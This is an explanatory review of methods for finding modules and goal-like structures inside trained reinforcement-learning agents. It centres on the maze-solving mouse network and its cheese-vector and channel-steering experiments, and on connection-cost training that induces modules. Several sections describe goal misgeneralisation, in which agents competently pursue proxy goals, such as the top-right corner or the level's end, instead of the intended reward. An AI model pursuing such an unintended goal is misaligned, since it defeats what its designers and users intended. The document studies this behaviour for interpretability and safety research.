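# Detecting learned modules and goal-like structures in reinforcement-learning agents: methods and how far they transfer

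## What counts as a module, a goal or a shard in a trained agent

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score. The result is usually a neural network, which consists of numbers that were set by training and that no one can read like code. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such networks compute. When a network controls an agent, they want to know whether it contains separable parts that do separate jobs, and whether anything inside it works as a goal, steering the agent towards some outcome even in situations it never met in training. Most of the detailed answers come from close, largely manual studies of a single trained network. Several groups have since tried to turn this work into procedures that others can rerun on another network. Judging their attempts requires clear definitions, because "module" and "goal" each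 have more than one meaning, and "shard" is a recent term that even sympathetic readers find hard to define.

### The agent and its network

The agent is the program in training, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a maze or a video game level. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, then receives the next state and a single number, the reward. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) treats this as a weaker form of supervised learning, because the reward shows only whether the agent is doing well, not what the right action would have been. Training produces the policy, the rule that links states to actions, written $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability of action $y$ in state $x$. A designer chooses the reward function, written $R(x,u)$ in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), which gives the reward for taking action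 $u$ in state $x$.

A policy network is a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs probabilities over actions. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the agent runs, but the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with every observation. Many agents also have a critic, which estimates future reward and helps with training. In these agents, the part that picks the actions is called the actor.

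Three architectures come up repeatedly. In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across an image, so it can respond to the same shape anywhere in the image. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at the next step, which gives it a memory.

### Structural and functional modules

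A structural module is a group of neurons connected more strongly to each other than to the rest of the network. A functional module is a part of the network that does one identifiable job with some independence from the rest. A structural module may not be a functional one.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a case small enough to check. Their network had two recurrent groups of 25 neurons, and each group saw an image of one handwritten digit. The correct output depended on the digits and on whether both were odd or both even, so in principle the groups could divide the work cleanly and exchange one bit. The experimenters controlled $p$, the fraction of possible links between the groups that actually existed. The standard measure of structural modularity, $Q$, compares the connections inside groups with what random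 wiring would put there, and for this network it comes to

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

With no links between the two groups, $Q$ is 0.5. With a tenth of those links in place, it is still about 0.41, which would normally count as very modular. Yet even with $Q$ above 0.4, the two groups specialised only weakly on three different measures, and specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ neared its maximum. Specialisation also depended on factors outside the wiring, such as how independent the two digits were. This was a toy network trained by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, but one counterexample is enough to show that separate groups in the wiring don't always do separate jobs.

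The inference fails in the other direction too. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that one function uses their sum while another uses their difference. Deleting either neuron would disrupt both functions, even though the functions are completely separate and lie along different directions in the space of activations. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found something like this in recurrent networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. They tested for a double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience research on brain damage, which requires that removing one part impairs task A but spares task B, and that removing another part does the reverse. In networks with the tanh activation function, which squeezes each output between −1 and 1, deleting the neurons most associated with each of two unrelated tasks gave a double-dissociation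 score of 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 when the researchers first searched for a rotation of the activation space and then deleted directions instead of neurons. It reached 0.47 with a looser transformation, which allowed directions that were not at right angles.

The search needs data from both tasks and the correct outputs for each, so anyone using it on an unfamiliar agent must already know which two functions to look for.

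Wiring can also be misleading evidence of modules. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) compared networks built from separate experts with a fully connected network trained on the same objective. The objective alone induced functional modularity in the fully connected network, though separate wiring improved the result further. The fully connected network developed strong inhibitory connections that kept its functions apart by cancelling unwanted activity. A detector that adds up the sizes of connections and ignores their signs would count these as links between the groups they separate.

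*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) tracked functional and structural modularity in recurrent networks trained to reduce the information that their parts share. Functional modularity, measured from correlated activity, rose early in training, and structural modularity followed gradually. If other networks develop in the same order, an analyst who looks only at weights could stop training too soon and report that the network has no modules.

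### Goals, and why reward does not reveal them

A goal-like structure is an internal representation or mechanism that steers behaviour towards a particular outcome across different situations. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that combine with knowledge about the world to guide behaviour. Working across different situations is what separates a goal from a habit, so psychologists test for goals by changing the environment. For example, after a rat has learned to find water in a maze, the experimenter moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, that counts as evidence of a goal; if it keeps going there, the running was probably a habit.

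Abel and Ho also note that reinforcement learning conventionally defines the agent's goal as accumulating reward. This convention works well for specifying tasks, but it does not imply that a trained network contains anything corresponding to the reward function.

A hypothetical robot in a grid of rooms earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a battery, which lies on a blue mat in every training layout. Training might produce a battery-seeker, whose network locates batteries and steers towards them; a mat-seeker, which does the same for blue mats; or a rule-follower, which has learned turns ("left at the pillar") that lead to the right place in the training layouts. All three are trained on the same reward function and succeed every time in those layouts. They behave differently when the battery and mat are in separate rooms and there are unfamiliar obstacles. The battery-seeker still reaches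 the battery, the mat-seeker finds its way round the obstacles but stops at the mat, and the rule-follower gets stuck against a wall.

The mat-seeker's error is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its training reward was meant to teach. The rule-follower shows a capability failure. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and produced real examples. They trained an agent on a platform game in which the coin, the only source of reward, always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin at test time, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this error.

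In another of their experiments, the reward in training was a yellow line, and in the test the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. No one could have told from its training record beforehand whether it was pursuing yellow things or lines.

The formal version of the definition compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that an agent runs through. One explanation is a mixture of agents, each pursuing some reward function $R$:

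$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R).$$

Here $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$ is the prior probability of each reward function. The other explanation, $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$, is a similar mixture of "devices", policies that optimise nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward at test time is low but $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average. The analyst chooses the priors, and whether anyone can measure goals objectively this way is disputed. The same behaviour can also fit more than one goal. The platform-game agent might have been heading right or heading for a tall left-facing wall, and the team needed further experiments to favour "right". Those experiments also suggested that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin, so it is awkward to speak of the agent as having one goal.

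Making an agent more capable does not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a model of its environment and a biased internal estimate of reward. Improving the environment model would make the policy plan more competently and could take the agent further towards the wrong goal.

### Shards, and the single-circuit alternative

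In a 2022 theory of human values, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that a mind may have many partial motives instead of one goal. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, defines shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry fires, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, become more likely in similar company.

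By this definition, a shard is active in some contexts but not others, unlike a utility function, which ranks every outcome all the time. Past reward shapes a shard, but the shard need not aim at reward now. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* points out that some agents would behave exactly as before if their reward function were replaced by one that always gave zero reward. The essay broadly accepts the definition but criticizes it as too broad to easily yield predictions that are both non-obvious and falsifiable for agents trained with ordinary policy-gradient methods, which strengthen whatever computations preceded reward.

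The idea of a shard can be made more precise by reading it as a claim about wiring: training builds several loosely coupled circuits, each implementing a behaviour that earned reward in the past. A circuit becomes active when the present situation resembles those earlier ones, and the active circuits compete to determine the action. Alternatively, the agent might have one large circuit. Each reward event would then change weights all over the network, slightly shifting the probabilities of all actions, and no separable part would be responsible for, say, seeking batteries. A network could also combine separate circuits for interpreting the scene with a single step for choosing the action, in which case its separable parts would be perceptual and would not promote any particular behaviour.

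Damaging the network is one way to test between these pictures. Removing a loosely coupled circuit should abolish one behaviour and leave the others intact, whereas damaging a single tangled circuit should degrade everything at once. Saha and colleagues' result complicates the test, since deleting neurons makes their tanh networks look like one tangled circuit, but deleting the right directions makes them look fairly modular. Behaviour can also hint at several influences. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, perhaps because a weak pull towards coins survived beside the strong pull to the right. Finding out whether the two pulls had separate machinery would require examining the network's internals.

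A module is not necessarily a goal. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) found modules that each control movement along one axis of a grid, and a left-right module is equally useful to an agent seeking a battery and one seeking a mat. A goal could also exist without a module of its own, as a direction in activation space that involves every neuron in a layer, or as a product of several modules working together. If the wiring claim holds, a shard would be a functional module with a trigger, but it might not count as a goal if it only produces a habitual action.

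### The stages of detection, and two kinds of transfer

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing what the components do and validating the descriptions. Work on modules in agents follows roughly the same order, with an optional first stage in which researchers induce modules by altering the training so that separate parts are more likely to form. This makes the later stages easier, but the network then differs from the one ordinary training would have produced. Researchers next detect modules by running an algorithm that divides the network into candidate parts, and characterise a part by working out what it does. They validate the description by checking it against behaviour that it predicts and that they did not use in writing it.

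The later stages rely on interventions, probes and steering vectors. An intervention is a deliberate change to weights or activations, made to see how behaviour changes. The bluntest kind is ablation, which deletes a group of neurons. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen concept from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the mat's location from the robot's activations, the information is present, but the policy may not use it. A steering vector is a direction added to or subtracted from the activations to change behaviour. One common method is to subtract the average activations over scenes without a mat from the average over scenes with one, and add the difference while the robot runs. If the robot then heads for a spot with no mat, the direction has at least some causal effect on its movement.

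Interventions are stronger evidence than correlations, but they can also mislead. Béna and Goodman cite neuroscience work showing that single-lesion experiments can give a biased picture of causation, even when they produce a double dissociation.

Transfer between networks can mean two things. Procedure transfer means that the same method can be run on another network, perhaps after retuning. Finding transfer means that the structure found in one network also turns up in another. Saha and colleagues ran their procedure unchanged on networks that differed in their activation function. With softplus, whose outputs are never negative, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, and deleting neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.59. With tanh, 30% specialised and the score was 0.00. The procedure therefore transferred, but the finding of specialised neurons did not. The finding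 of separable directions transferred more weakly, with scores after a rotation of 0.73 for softplus and 0.37 for tanh.

Findings about behaviour can also transfer while the mechanism stays unknown. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralised goals across training runs with different random seeds, but two agents that both run to the right may use quite different circuits.

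## How goals were found by hand in one maze-solving network

The most detailed search for goals inside one trained agent was done on a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of the network responsible for the mouse's choice of destination, then used those parts to redirect it. Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues had already described much of the work, including their hunches and mistakes, in a forum post of the same title in March 2023. Alex Turner, who had helped to propose shard theory, supervised the project. He expected the network to have several goals that became active in different contexts, and this expectation motivated many of the experiments.

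### A network with two candidate goals

Mini and colleagues studied networks from a family of 15 maze-solvers that Langosco and colleagues had trained while researching goal misgeneralisation. Each network controls a mouse that starts at the bottom left of a randomly generated maze, in which exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. For network number $n$, the cheese appeared during training only within the $n \times n$ squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the $n=5$ network, which had trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps and by the end reached the cheese in nearly every training episode.

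Langosco and colleagues tested agents in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then enlarged the region where cheese could appear in training step by step, up to size 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding the cheese, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The $n=5$ network, trained with a region of size 5, goes to the cheese in some mazes, to the top right in others, and to neither in a few.

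The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It takes a 64 × 64 colour image of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions (four moves and standing still). It has no memory, so these probabilities depend only on the current image.

### Predicting which way the mouse would go

The team first asked whether the choice between cheese and corner was random or depended on the maze. In many mazes the network doesn't have to choose, because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. The informative mazes have a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. The team ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and whose cheese lay outside the familiar 5 × 5 region.

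The researchers computed eleven features for each maze. Ten were distances between landmarks (the cheese, the decision square and the top right), measured either in a straight line or in steps along the path. The eleventh described the position of the cheese on the grid. They then fitted logistic regressions, which used a weighted sum of features to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would is right 71.4% of the time, and six of the features, each used alone, gave more accurate predictions. Many of these six measure nearly the same thing, though. For example, the straight-line and step distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. When features are this strongly correlated, a regression can give a feature's coefficient the wrong sign.

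This had already caused trouble. The regression in the forum post had used four features, one of which had a sign that nobody on the team could explain. A reader warned about the correlations, and the team reran the analysis on thousands of random splits of the data and on random subsets of the features. The puzzling feature turned out to be an artefact. Three others kept their signs, and Mini and colleagues reported that these three together predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy:

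- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances is greater. The distance from cheese to corner matters most. Dropping it lowers accuracy to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowers it by less than a percentage point. Turner and colleagues describe one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese on its way to the top right, and another, with the cheese farther from the corner, where it doesn't make a two-square detour.

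The third feature matters most to the theory and has the weakest support. An agent that valued cheese and discounted delayed rewards would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance, because a wall can put a neighbouring square twenty steps away. The team therefore took the effect of straight-line distance as a sign that visual closeness to cheese triggers cheese-seeking, much as shard theory would suggest. But in a second batch of 10,000 runs, this feature did not help in some of the regressions, as the team acknowledged in the discussion under the forum post. Mini and colleagues later fitted the same three features to the networks in the family with $n$ from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The first two features had the expected sign in all thirteen networks, but the third had a coefficient of exactly zero in three and the wrong sign in one.

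A single fixed goal might also produce some of these patterns. For example, the team suggested an agent that gains value from being near the corner and a fixed bonus from the cheese, discounts the future, and has not learned that reaching the cheese ends the episode. They doubted that this model would match the data in detail, but they didn't check. The statistics show that the mouse's choice depends on the maze in a partly predictable way, but they don't identify the mechanism.

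### The cheese vector

The first edit that the team tried on the network was a subtraction. They took a maze $m$ with the mouse at its starting square, ran the network once with the cheese in place and once with the cheese deleted from the image, and recorded the activations $A$ at one layer about halfway through. The difference is the cheese vector, an early steering vector for a reinforcement-learning agent:

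$$v(m) = A(m, x_{\text{cheese}}, x_{\text{start}}) - A(m, \varnothing, x_{\text{start}}).$$

In a toy network with two activations, if the image with cheese gave (1, 3) and the image without it gave (0, 2), the vector would be (1, 1). The real one has 32,768 entries. As the mouse then moved through the maze, the team changed the activations at that layer on every step to

$$A'(m, x_{\text{cheese}}, x_{\text{agent}}) = A(m, x_{\text{cheese}}, x_{\text{agent}}) + \alpha\, v(m),$$

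with $\alpha = -1$. At the starting square this is trivial, since the subtraction gives back exactly the activations for the maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, that identity no longer holds, and there was no guarantee that a fixed vector would do anything sensible.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector substantially lowered the probability that the mouse turned towards the cheese at the decision square, and the mouse generally carried on towards the top right. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the policy partly incoherent, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the network. Adding the cheese vector, with $\alpha = +1$, did almost nothing.

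To explain this asymmetry, Peli Grietzer, who did much of the team's data analysis, suggested that subtracting the vector might remove the network's ability to detect cheese at one place in the image. Adding the vector would then strengthen a signal that was already strong enough. The team tested two predictions of this idea. The first was that a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. Mazes are numbered by the random seed used to generate them. The vector from maze 0 worked in maze 795, where the cheese is in the same position, but failed in maze 3. Judging by eye, the team estimated the tolerance at about two squares.

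The second prediction is that subtracting the vector should produce the same behaviour as deleting the cheese from the picture. This held at every square in mazes 0 and 12, but in maze 7 the mouse's action probabilities with the vector subtracted differed visibly from those with the cheese deleted. Mini and colleagues concluded that hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete approximation of what the subtraction does, and they didn't explain the remaining difference.

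A commenter on the forum post argued that subtracting the cheese should work in early layers for uninteresting reasons. At the input layer, it would just erase the cheese from the picture, and the early layers of a vision network mostly decode the picture. The commenter thought the layer where the subtraction stops working would be the informative one, because the network must have begun choosing its moves by then. Finding that layer requires repeating the subtraction at each layer, but the published results cover only one.

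The team built a second vector, for the corner, by editing a maze so that a path led to its extreme top-right square and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, although the team had expected the two edits to interfere with each other.

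### Picking out the cheese channels

At the layer where the team subtracted the cheese vector, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each 16 × 16. Because the network is convolutional, a position in a grid corresponds roughly to a position in the maze. Ulisse Mini had built an editor for moving walls and cheese, and Turner had built a display that redrew the channels whenever the maze changed. Grietzer used these tools to look through the channels that the cheese vector affected, and found that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, cheese-seeking became slightly but reliably weaker, and nothing else seemed to change.

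The team then looked through all 128 channels while moving the cheese, and judged that eleven of them tracked it.

The researchers used resampling to test whether the eleven channels carry only the location of the cheese. If so, replacing the channels' activations with those from a different maze should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze, the mouse should act as though its own cheese had moved there. Over 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The gap is evidence that the channels carry the cheese's location, but they can't carry only that, or the second figure would be close to zero.

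A second measure gave less favorable results. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes and compared the eleven chosen channels with eleven others picked at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in another place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese matters for the chosen channels and not for the random ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But the chosen channels also disturb behaviour more than the random ones when the cheese stays in the same place, where the hypothesis predicts almost no effect. Turner admitted that these numbers were weaker than he expected. He suggested that the team had picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour in general, and that averaging over every square hides large changes at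 a few important ones. Both explanations are plausible. The first also shows a drawback of choosing channels by eye, which is that people tend to pick influential channels, whatever information those channels carry.

### Redirecting the mouse

Turner guessed that if he moved the positive values in channel 55, the mouse would follow. He set one activation in the channel, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5 and let the rest of the computation run normally. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

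The edit worked reliably for targets towards the upper right, but much less reliably for targets far from the path between the mouse's starting square and the top-right corner. When a commenter asked for success rates in the largest mazes, Turner gave an off-the-cuff estimate of 50% for targets in the top left and about 14% for targets in the bottom right.

For the paper, the team measured the effect at every square. Suppose that the shortest path from the start to a target square takes $t$ steps, and that at step $i$ the policy gives the action that follows this path a probability of $p_i$. The normalised path probability is the geometric mean of these numbers:

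$$(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_t)^{1/t}.$$

Taking the $t$-th root keeps long paths from scoring badly just because they are long. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels with a smaller value of +1.0. A score of 0.65 on a ten-step path means the mouse has only about a 1% chance of following that path exactly, but it can still reach the square after deviating, so the scores are not success rates. The averages also include squares on the way to the top right, which the unedited mouse would have approached anyway. The edit also raised the score at every distance from that route, which is better evidence that it works.

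Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues inferred that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. The hand search had therefore found some of the mechanisms but not all of them, and the team knew this only because they could compare their edits with real cheese in the environment.

### Whether the channels hold a goal or a location

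A commenter on the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation, since it changes when the cheese moves, just as a record of the cheese's location would. Editing the channel would then be like moving a pin on someone's map, which changes where they walk but not what they want.

Turner replied that motivation has to consist of something. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a target that normally coincides with the cheese, which includes a channel that supplies the target. The team also pointed out that editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain regions of the maze. They took this as evidence of several cheese-seeking computations with slightly different triggers. The commenter answered that edits to beliefs would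 not give reliable control over an agent capable of complicated plans, and Turner agreed.

The experiments fit the commenter's description at least as well as Turner's. Resampling and editing both show that the channels pass on a location that later layers use as a target. On this evidence, channel 55 supplies the input to a goal-like structure, and the steering happens in later layers. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels.

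That July, a project on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), provided some evidence about the downstream part. Many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to a direction, such as up or left. When the cheese is inside the familiar 5 × 5 region, following those directions leads to it. When the cheese is outside, the channels often indicate the route to the top right instead. According to the discussion under *Localizing goal misgeneralization*, later stages add up the support for each move, and the mouse makes the move with the larger total. A reader remarked that this was essentially what shard theory describes, and the researcher behind the project agreed. The evidence also fits a more mundane explanation, that a single direction-finding mechanism works badly when the cheese is in an unfamiliar place.

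### Testing whether cheese matters only nearby

If cheese-seeking depends on context, the cheese should have no effect on the mouse in some parts of the maze. A follow-up study in September 2024 looked for such places in the same network, using 15 × 15 mazes with all the walls removed. Without cheese, the mouse headed clearly for the upper right only when it was near an edge or corner. In the middle, its moves showed no consistent direction. A square-by-square comparison with the empty maze showed that placing cheese in each corner and near the centre changed the action probabilities sharply near the cheese but hardly at all far away.

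The follow-up used probes to find where in the network this boundary arises. The author trained logistic regressions to tell from a layer's activations whether the maze contained cheese, using data that covered every combination of mouse and cheese positions. Given enough activations, the probes reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy in most layers, and 90% at the final layer, which chooses the action. This contradicted the author's prediction that probes on late layers would fail when the mouse was far from the cheese because the network would have dropped the information by then. At the layer where Mini and colleagues had found their cheese channels, one well-chosen activation was enough to tell whether the maze contained cheese.

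A different measurement did show an effect of distance. The author fixed the cheese in the bottom-left corner, moved the mouse away along the diagonal, and measured at each position how much the activations changed when the cheese was deleted. Early layers changed by about the same amount wherever the mouse was. Later layers, especially the fully connected layer near the output, changed more when the mouse was close, and this difference faded at about four diagonal squares from the cheese. That roughly matches the range over which cheese affected the mouse's moves.

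So the information that cheese exists reaches almost the whole network, but its influence on the action is local and seems to arise late. This usefully refines the shard account and is a case of probes finding information that the policy hardly used. The study was correlational, though. It proposed isolating and editing the feature that encodes the distance between mouse and cheese, but did not do so. Mazes without walls are also very different from anything the network met in training, which may explain the aimless behaviour in the middle of the empty maze better than shards do.

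### The objection that the regime is too narrow

In the forum post's test mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 69.1% of the time. A critic of the behavioural statistics argued that the account of competing goals depends on this middling figure, because a network that nearly always found the cheese would leave little for the three distance features to predict and could be described more simply and accurately as a cheese-seeker. The critic also thought the mixed behaviour was fragile, since the mouse would probably have learned to find the cheese anywhere if it had appeared in training on 25 squares scattered over the maze instead of 25 packed into one corner. A stronger learning algorithm might have produced the same result with the original cheese placement.

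The team replied that the network was neither undertrained nor too small, since it solved nearly every training maze, and so did a version with a quarter of the channels per layer. They reported that the cheese-vector results held qualitatively across networks trained with cheese regions of sizes 2 to 15. Even the size-15 network, whose training region covers many mazes entirely, sometimes went to the top right instead of the cheese. Mini had also retrained networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour. The team largely accepted the point about scattered squares, agreeing that such training would probably produce something closer to a cheese goal that operates everywhere.

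Neither side ran that experiment during the exchange. The reply shows convincingly that the behaviour is not a quirk of one training run. The critic has the stronger case on the broader charge, because Langosco and colleagues had already found that location influences behaviour less as the training region grows. The number of goals an analyst finds in such a network therefore depends heavily on how varied its training was. The objection weakens the findings more than the methods, because a network that only sought cheese would still need some internal record of where the cheese is, and resampling could be used to look for it.

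### Where the work relied on people

The team needed very little computation and a great deal of judgement. To repeat the analysis on an unfamiliar agent without that judgement, a pipeline would have to replace these choices:

- Which objects might be goals. Langosco and colleagues had designed the mazes so that cheese and corner would come apart, so the team had two candidates before they looked inside the network. All eleven regression features describe the cheese, the top right or the decision square. A pull towards anything else would have appeared only as unexplained error.
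- Which situations to test. The decision square exists because each maze has a single shortest path to every destination. In an open environment, someone would have to work out where two goals recommend different actions.
- Which layer to edit. The team computed the cheese vector, the corner vector and the channel edits at one layer about halfway through the network, and found the channels there because the vector had worked there.
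- Which channels track the object. People picked eleven out of 128 by looking at them, which was feasible because each channel is a small picture that lines up with the maze. A fully connected layer offers no such picture.
- Which pairs of inputs to contrast. The cheese vector requires two images that are identical except for the cheese, and the corner vector requires knowing that opening a path to the extreme top right would increase the corner's pull. Both also require an editor that can produce the altered maze.
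- How large to make an edit. The team tuned the value of +5.5 by hand on maze 0 and adjusted the eleven-channel edit to redirect the mouse as well as possible.
- When two behaviours count as the same. The team compared maps of the mouse's preferred moves by eye to decide that subtracting the vector matched hiding the cheese in maze 12 and failed to match it in maze 7.

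## Training a policy so that separate modules form

The mouse's network was hard to divide into modules partly because its training had not encouraged modules to form. Soligo and colleagues changed the training to encourage them. The first stage of their pipeline gives each neuron a position, penalizes long connections more than short ones, and swaps neurons' positions to shorten the most important connections. Later stages automatically divide the network into modules and test what each one does. On small navigation tasks, this training produced policy networks with a separate module for each axis of movement, though the agents performed somewhat worse.

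### What a connection costs

The neurons in a fully connected network have no natural positions, so Soligo and colleagues assigned them. A neuron's height $y$ is the number of its layer, and the neurons in each layer start out evenly spaced across a width of 1. Training then minimises a connection cost along with the usual reinforcement-learning loss:

$$L_{cc}=\lambda_{cc}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w^{ij}_l|+1\big),\qquad d_{ij}=\sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2}.$$

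Here $w^{ij}_l$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ in neighbouring layers, $\lambda_{cc}$ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and $d_s$ controls how much length matters relative to the size of the weight. The published formula has $y_i+y_j$, but this one uses $y_i-y_j$ because only the difference fits the published distance range of 1 to √2.

The logarithm pushes training towards networks with few connections. If the distance factor is 1, the penalty is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ for a single weight of 1 and $2\ln 1.5 = 0.81$ for two weights of 0.5. The more common L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favour one strong connection over two weak ones. When the team compared the two penalties at similar levels of performance, the logarithmic one produced more isolated modules, meaning that more of each module's total connection weight was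 inside the module.

The team set $d_s$ to 0.95. The penalty on a weight of 1 is then 0.049 for a straight connection ($d=1$) and 0.38 for a full diagonal ($d=\sqrt2$), nearly eight times as much. With $d_s=0$ the two penalties would be 0.69 and 0.88, so length would matter much less. Setting $d_s=1$ removes the penalty on straight connections, and networks trained this way kept many of them. Their modules were highly isolated but corresponded poorly to groups of neurons that were active together.

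Neurons' starting positions are arbitrary, so two neurons that need to work together may begin at opposite ends of their layers. With a distance penalty alone, gradient descent, which improves a network by many small changes to its weights, can weaken the connection between them but can't move them closer. The algorithm therefore stops at intervals to relocate neurons. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the total weight of their connections and takes the top ten. For each of these, it tries every other position in the layer and makes the swap that lowers the penalty most. Neurons keep their weights when they move, so the network computes exactly what it did before, but its important connections now incur a smaller penalty.

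### Agents on three small grids

Soligo and colleagues used three tasks built on MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In "go to key", the agent must reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 × 4 grid. In "dynamic obstacles", it must reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles, also on a 4 × 4 grid. The third task is the obstacle problem on a 3 × 3 × 2 grid, where the agent can also step forwards and backwards. A success earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so an agent's average return is also its success rate. An episode ends in failure if the agent hits an obstacle, reaches the wrong key or takes more than 100 steps.

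The agents receive symbolic inputs rather than images, mainly the coordinates of each object relative to the agent. The actor and the critic are separate fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the connection cost applies only to the actor. The team trained both networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

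The penalty was zero for the first 20% of training, to give the network time to learn the task, and then rose to full strength by the 30% mark. After 4 million frames, the team pruned the network by deleting every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer, along with hidden neurons that had almost no connections left. They then fine-tuned the remaining network for 2 million frames without the penalty. An appendix gives a different split, with pruning after 80% of training. Fine-tuning raised returns without making the modules less isolated.

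As $\lambda_{cc}$ increased, the networks began to separate in their second and third layers of weights, while the first layer still shared inputs between the modules. Relocation also moved the inputs and outputs, which aligned the left-right coordinates with the left-right actions and did the same for the other axes. With a strong enough penalty, the modules in both obstacle tasks became completely independent. The modules in "go to key" never fully separated, because both kept using the input that identifies the correct key. An agent needs that information whichever way it moves, so a complete split would have made the task impossible.

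In the additional runs shown, the obstacle tasks produced the same structure each time, but "Go to key" produced two different structures. One resembled the obstacle networks. In the other, a single action lost all its connections, though the agent could still take it when the scores for the other three actions were low enough.

These tasks make the division by axis unusually easy to find. Most of the inputs are each a coordinate along a single axis, and every action moves the agent along one axis, so the designers had separated much of the problem before training. An agent that sees only pixels would have to work out the coordinates first, and a penalty on long connections might not produce such cleanly separated modules.

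### What each ingredient adds, and what it costs

To separate the effects of distance weighting and relocation, the team trained networks without one or both. Each made modules more isolated, but the effect shrank as the penalty on connections grew, perhaps because a strong penalty leaves only a few separate pathways. Only distance weighting improved the match between modules found from the weights and modules found from correlated activity, and this benefit grew with the penalty. With relocation, more weights could be removed for a given loss of performance, probably because relocation shortened the important connections before the penalty could remove them.

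The table shows the price at the point where modules emerged.

| Task | Approximate $\lambda_{cc}$ | Fall in return | Reduction in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic obstacles | 0.02 | 11.4% | 90.5% |
| Dynamic obstacles in 3D | 0.04 | 12.5% | 96.5% |
| Go to key | 0.02 | 0.8% | 89% |

Training took 17% longer on average, mostly because of the extra penalty term. Once trained, the smaller networks take less compute to run and are easier to interpret.

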